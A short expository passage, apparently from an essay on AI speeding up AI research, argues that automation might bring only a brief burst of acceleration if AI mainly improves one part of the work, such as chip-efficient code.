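Crossing the threshold might also bring only a short burst of acceleration. AI may help with some parts of model development much more than others, as OpenAI's success rates suggest. Suppose AI is best at making code use chips more efficiently, and the code is now half as efficient as it could be. Progress could accelerate until that efficiency doubled, then slow down unless AI also became good at the other parts of the work.
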